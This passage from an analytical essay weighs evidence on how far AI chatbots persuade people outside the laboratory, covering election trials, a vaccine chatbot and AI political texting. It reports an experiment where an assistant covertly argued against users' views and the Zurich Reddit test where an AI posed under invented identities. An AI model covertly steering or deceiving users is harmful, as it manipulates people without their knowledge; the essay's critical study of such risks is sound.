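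We also cannot infer how often chatbots cause such deaths. According to the World Health Organization, about nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If a billion people use chatbots and their risk is average, about 90,000 of them will die by suicide in a year even if chatbots have no effect. Hundreds of cases in which someone had talked to a chatbot beforehand would therefore not show that chatbots had raised the rate. A 1% increase caused by chatbots would mean about 900 more deaths a year, but it would be very hard to detect in national statistics.

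Companies could learn more by introducing new safeguards to randomly chosen groups of users at different times. With users' consent, independent researchers could then compare the hospital records of those who have the safeguards with the records of those still waiting. This would show whether the safeguards prevent harm, and nobody would be deliberately exposed to a more dangerous chatbot than the one they already use.

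## Do the laboratory effects appear outside the laboratory?

Participants in a paid study agree to give the AI about ten minutes of attention, and nobody argues the other side. The petition or donation page appears as soon as the conversation ends. Outside a study, most people ignore the AI's message. Those who respond may hear the opposing case the same evening, and they may have to remember to act a week later.

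To see how much this matters, let $d$ be the effect on people who have the conversation and can act at once. Let $s$ be the share of the target group who see the message, $e$ the share of those who talk to the AI, and $a$ the share of those it persuades who still act when they get the chance. The effect on the whole group is then

$$s \times e \times a \times d$$

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) provide a real figure for $e$ in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They ran an advert on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9%) said at least two things to the chatbot. Suppose a charity aims a similar advert at 100,000 people, and its chatbot is as effective as the one that raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points.

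| Stage | Share who remain | People |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | | 100,000 |
| See the advert | 40% (assumed) | 40,000 |
| Talk to the chatbot | 0.9% (from the Meta advert) | 354 |
| Sign because of it, if they can sign at once | 19.7% | 70 |
| Sign because of it, if they have to come back a week later | 50% of those (assumed) | 35 |

The chatbot is as persuasive as before, but its effect on the target group is 0.035 percentage points, more than 500 times smaller, mainly because many people see the advert but don't start a conversation. The calculation assumes that people who start a conversation are like the study's participants. They may instead already care about the cause, which would make them easy to mobilise, but more of them would have signed anyway.

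The effect shrinks much less when the user starts the conversation. If our saver asks an assistant about her pension, $s$ and $e$ are both 1.

### What it costs to persuade a voter

Simon's figures of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with AI and $100 with traditional campaigning come from a study by Chen and colleagues, though the preprint gives $74 rather than $75. In a survey experiment, a chatbot and a video of a teacher each raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. The increase was about 13 points immediately and 5 points a month later. To calculate the cost per persuaded voter, the researchers divided the cost of reaching one person by the lasting effect.

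| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, through an unpaid Meta advert | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advert offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through a paid survey site | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The result depends mainly on the assumed effects. Chen and colleagues assumed that the chatbot keeps its full laboratory effect outside a study, but that an advert keeps only 1% of its effect because viewers pay less attention. The 1% figure was the lowest estimate from the 12 academics and campaign professionals they asked. The median estimate was 14% and the highest was 60%.

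At the median, adverts would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, it would cost between about $340 and $530 per persuaded voter. Someone who chooses to talk to a chatbot is probably more attentive than someone waiting for an advert to end, so the chatbot's effect may shrink less outside the laboratory. But even if the chatbot kept its full effect, it would be cheaper than adverts only if they kept less than about 2% of theirs.

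Newer models change the cost estimate less than this assumption does. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports experiments with 19,145 people in which four models from 2025 raised support for the same fees policy by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. If the lasting effects differed in the same proportion, the chatbot's cost would fall by about a third.

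A "persuaded voter" in these estimates is someone who says they support a policy, so changing a vote could cost much more. A campaign also can't buy unlimited conversations. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the $1 advert to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters.

### Hidden persuasion by an assistant people already use

A company with a popular assistant can reach its users without paying for their attention. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what such a company could achieve by changing its assistant's instructions. They built an assistant with web search and other common features, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version that argued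 against their view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion, while the others had an ordinary version. At the end, some of those with the ordinary version had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

| What participants experienced | Change in opinion (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 |
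| Eight weeks with the hidden instruction, averaged over everyone assigned to it | 0.034 |
| The same, estimated for people to whom the assistant actually made its case | 0.068 |

On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation moved support by 21 percentage points. The hidden instruction moved it by 1 point, which could easily be due to chance.

Lack of opportunity explains only part of the tenfold difference. The assistant never mentioned basic income to 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade, even after the researchers added a news story and suggested questions about economics to create more openings. But among those who did hear its case, the effect was still only about a fifth as large as in the open conversation. The people whose usual topics gave the assistant the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those whose topics gave it the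 fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

The hidden arguments were much weaker: the assistant typically devoted 54 words of a conversation to basic income, compared with 212 when it argued openly. The hidden arguments' influence may also have faded quickly, since the estimated effect was larger (0.14) among people who had a natural opening for the subject in the day before the survey. But participants' own behaviour determined who was in that group, so other differences between people could explain the larger effect.

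Participants whose assistant had the hidden instruction were slightly more likely to rate it as biased, and said they were less willing to keep using it. They did not use it detectably less during the study, but the researchers were paying everyone to have at least ten conversations a week. In ordinary use, some might have stopped using it.

The experiment measured opinions, so it doesn't show whether a hidden instruction could change what people do. It is also weak evidence about commercial steering, because people seldom raise politics with an assistant. In one week in September 2026, 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. On the researchers' platform, everyday questions about money and work were over 100 times as common as questions about abortion. An assistant with a secret preference for one pension fund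 could recommend it when someone asks which fund to buy.

Many people can discuss politics with chatbots even if those discussions are a small share of all chatbot conversations. According to Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, 10% to 15% of Americans use chatbots to learn about elections. Someone who asks about a candidate in one of her 200 conversations a year belongs to that group, although only half a per cent of her conversations are about politics.

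### Stated votes in three elections

Experiments during real campaigns might bring the evidence closer to action. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had people talk to an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The US conversations had three rounds and lasted about six minutes, according to Bailey and Torres's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (2025).

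The researchers asked participants which candidate they preferred, how likely they were to vote, and whom they would choose if the election were held that day. All three are survey answers rather than verified votes. The table compares the stated vote choices of people whose AI supported a candidate with those of people whose AI supported the rival.

| Election | Participants | Difference in the share who said they would vote for the AI's candidate |
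|---|---|---|
| US, 2024 | 2,306 | Harris 3.1 points, Trump 2.2 points |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | Carney 8.4 points, Poilievre 9.8 points |
| Poland, 2025, first round | 2,118 | Trzaskowski 9.5 points, Nawrocki 6.3 points |

These figures are larger than what one campaign could gain, because each is the difference between two groups that AIs had pushed in opposite directions. Among people who talked to the pro-Harris AI, for example, the share who said they would vote for her rose by 2.1 points.

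American partisans who talked to an AI arguing for their own side rated their chance of voting about 2 points higher on a 0-to-100 scale than those who talked to an AI arguing for the other side. At least half had already said they were certain to vote, so those people's ratings couldn't rise. The researchers could test this result against official turnout records.

The AI moved opinions much further on a question that voters knew less about. In Massachusetts, Lin and colleagues tested it on a 2024 ballot measure to legalise some psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without strong views, support was 23 points out of 100 higher when the AI argued for the measure than when it argued against it. In the presidential experiment, preference between the candidates differed by only 2.9 points. Canvassers also do better with ballot measures than with candidates, so party loyalty may limit AI persuasion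 as it limits theirs.

The setting also helped the AI. The researchers told American participants that it was neutral and non-judgemental, which a campaign couldn't honestly say about its own chatbot. They explained at the end that the AI had instructions to persuade them.

### A trial with vaccination records

One trial outside politics checked behaviour against official records. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,671 parents of girls at ten Chinese middle schools. HPV is the virus that causes almost all cervical cancer. Parents in these areas had to pay for the vaccine themselves, at about $48 a dose for a Chinese one or $183 for an imported one that covers more strains.

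The researchers randomly assigned whole school classes. Parents in half the classes had two weeks' access to a GPT-4 chatbot that drew its answers from official health information. Parents in the other classes received only the usual local promotion of the vaccine.

| Outcome after two weeks | Chatbot | Usual promotion | How the researchers knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter vaccinated | 1.3% | 0.1% | Official records |
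| Vaccination booked | 5.8% | 1.7% | Parents' reports |
| Consulted a health professional about it | 49.1% | 17.6% | Parents' reports |
| Willing to vaccinate | 70.9% | 68.1% | Parents' reports |

The trial's main result, 7.1% against 1.8%, combines the first two rows. Most of the difference comes from bookings, which parents could still cancel. Verified vaccinations differed by 1.2 percentage points, or 17 girls against one. That is close to the 1.05-point gain from American pharmacies' text reminders about COVID-19 boosters, and well below the 4.2-point gain from a $24 payment in Sweden.

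The comparison is biased against the chatbot in some ways. American patients paid nothing for reminders, while Chinese parents had to pay for the vaccine. Many of these parents also wanted the imported vaccine, which can take half a year or more to get. Some parents who booked would have had their daughters vaccinated after the two weeks ended.

In another way, the trial favours the chatbot, because its users received a link every four days and the other parents received no reminders. The reminders alone may have produced some of the bookings and vaccinations. Sending both groups the same number of messages, with a link to either the chatbot or an ordinary leaflet, would show what the conversation added.

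Behaviour changed without a clear change in opinion. Parents with the chatbot learned more about the vaccine, but their willingness to vaccinate and confidence in the vaccine did not rise significantly more than other parents'.

The trial also shows that an institution people trust can get most of them to try a chatbot. Class teachers recruited the parents, and at least 81% of those with access used the chatbot, about 90 times the rate in Chen and colleagues' Meta campaign. Most opened it only once or twice, typically for about three minutes at a time. A bank or employer could probably get many people to open its assistant too, whether or not the assistant's advice was good for them.

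### Political texts before the 2026 midterms

Campaigns have had no such advantage. In WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at Vector Political, which sends AI-written texts, said the firm had sent 2.5 million messages in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every 100 messages. He said 5% to 10% of people reply, and 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. These figures come from a vendor, and the reply rate is several times the 1.7% that Tadepalli reports for another campaign.

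Wisconsin Public Radio reports that the AI company Convos and the group Defend Our Courts used an assistant to text voters they had identified as undecided in Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election. The assistant offered to answer questions about Chris Taylor, the candidate they supported. Taylor won, but without a control group we can't tell whether the assistant gained her any votes. Vector's figures have a similar limit because they count conversations, not votes.

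### The covert test on Reddit

In the University of Zurich test on r/ChangeMyView, described earlier, the AI lacked several of the advantages it has in the laboratory. Nobody paid the forum's users to read the AI's comments, and other people were replying in the same discussions. Users post an opinion and publicly credit replies that change it, so the researchers could compare the AI's success with that of real users.

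People condemned the test because the users had not agreed to take part and the AI lied to them about painful subjects. According to Linch, the AI's invented identities included a rape victim and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers abandoned the study after the backlash. Linch calls the study unethical but thinks the deception makes it more realistic, since people who use AI for harmful persuasion will also lie.

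The test is still weak evidence about most audiences, because people come to this forum to hear arguments against their views. The AI's 98th-percentile rank also doesn't measure how often it succeeded. If most users rarely change anyone's mind, a commenter could reach that rank with a modest success rate.

The study provides even less evidence about action, because crediting a comment takes only a few seconds and the researchers didn't follow users to see whether they later voted, gave money or behaved differently in any other way.

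### Are the effects missing or just hard to see?

Tadepalli's argument relies on the lack of observed real-world effects. One reply is that these effects exist but are too small to notice. We can test this by calculating how large an effect on turnout must be for a good trial to detect it.

When about half of people vote, a trial with $n$ people in each of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in turnout of roughly $2/\sqrt{n}$. If a firm texted a random half of 2.5 million voters, it could detect a difference of about 0.18 percentage points. If only 1% of those it texted had a conversation with the chatbot, the chatbot would have to raise turnout among them by about 18 points to produce that difference, whereas human canvassers usually raise turnout by about 2 points.

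Chatbots had no visible effect on the 2026 midterms. We would expect this if they persuaded no one, but also if they were several times as effective as canvassers with the few people who talked to them.

A better trial would randomise people after they reply to a text. If 25,000 people replied and half of them then talked to a chatbot about something unrelated to voting, researchers could detect an effect of 1.8 percentage points in official turnout records.

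Another reply is that campaigns have only begun to use the technology. Convos launched in 2025 and worked on ten campaigns that year. It aimed for more than 100 in 2026 and had reached about half that number by July. This explanation is plausible for now, but it weakens with each election in which campaigns use AI widely without measurable gain.

The suggestion that successful influence goes unnoticed is harder to assess, because the foreign influence operations that OpenAI has exposed may be less skilled than those that went undetected. However, it is hard to influence millions of people secretly through a popular assistant. Velez and colleagues point out that the persuasion has to appear in the assistant's answers, so outsiders could look for it by asking the same questions repeatedly and comparing the replies. A person who uses AI to win over one official leaves much less evidence.

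Strong evidence against the sceptics would include a trial in which a chatbot raised recorded turnout by 5 or 10 points among people who had replied to an ordinary text, or internal records from an influence operation showing that its targets had sent money or leaked documents because of what an AI told them. But the trial would not refute Simon's point about attention if very few people replied to the text.

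The opposite view would be much weaker if several large trials of this kind found effects near zero after AI texting had become routine. This would suggest that the experiments with paid volunteers had overstated how persuasive AI is, even with people who are willing to talk to it. It would not settle whether AI can get people to act in private matters. A bank could test that by randomly varying whether its assistant mentions a suitable fund first or last, then checking how much money customers move and whether they still want the fund a year later.
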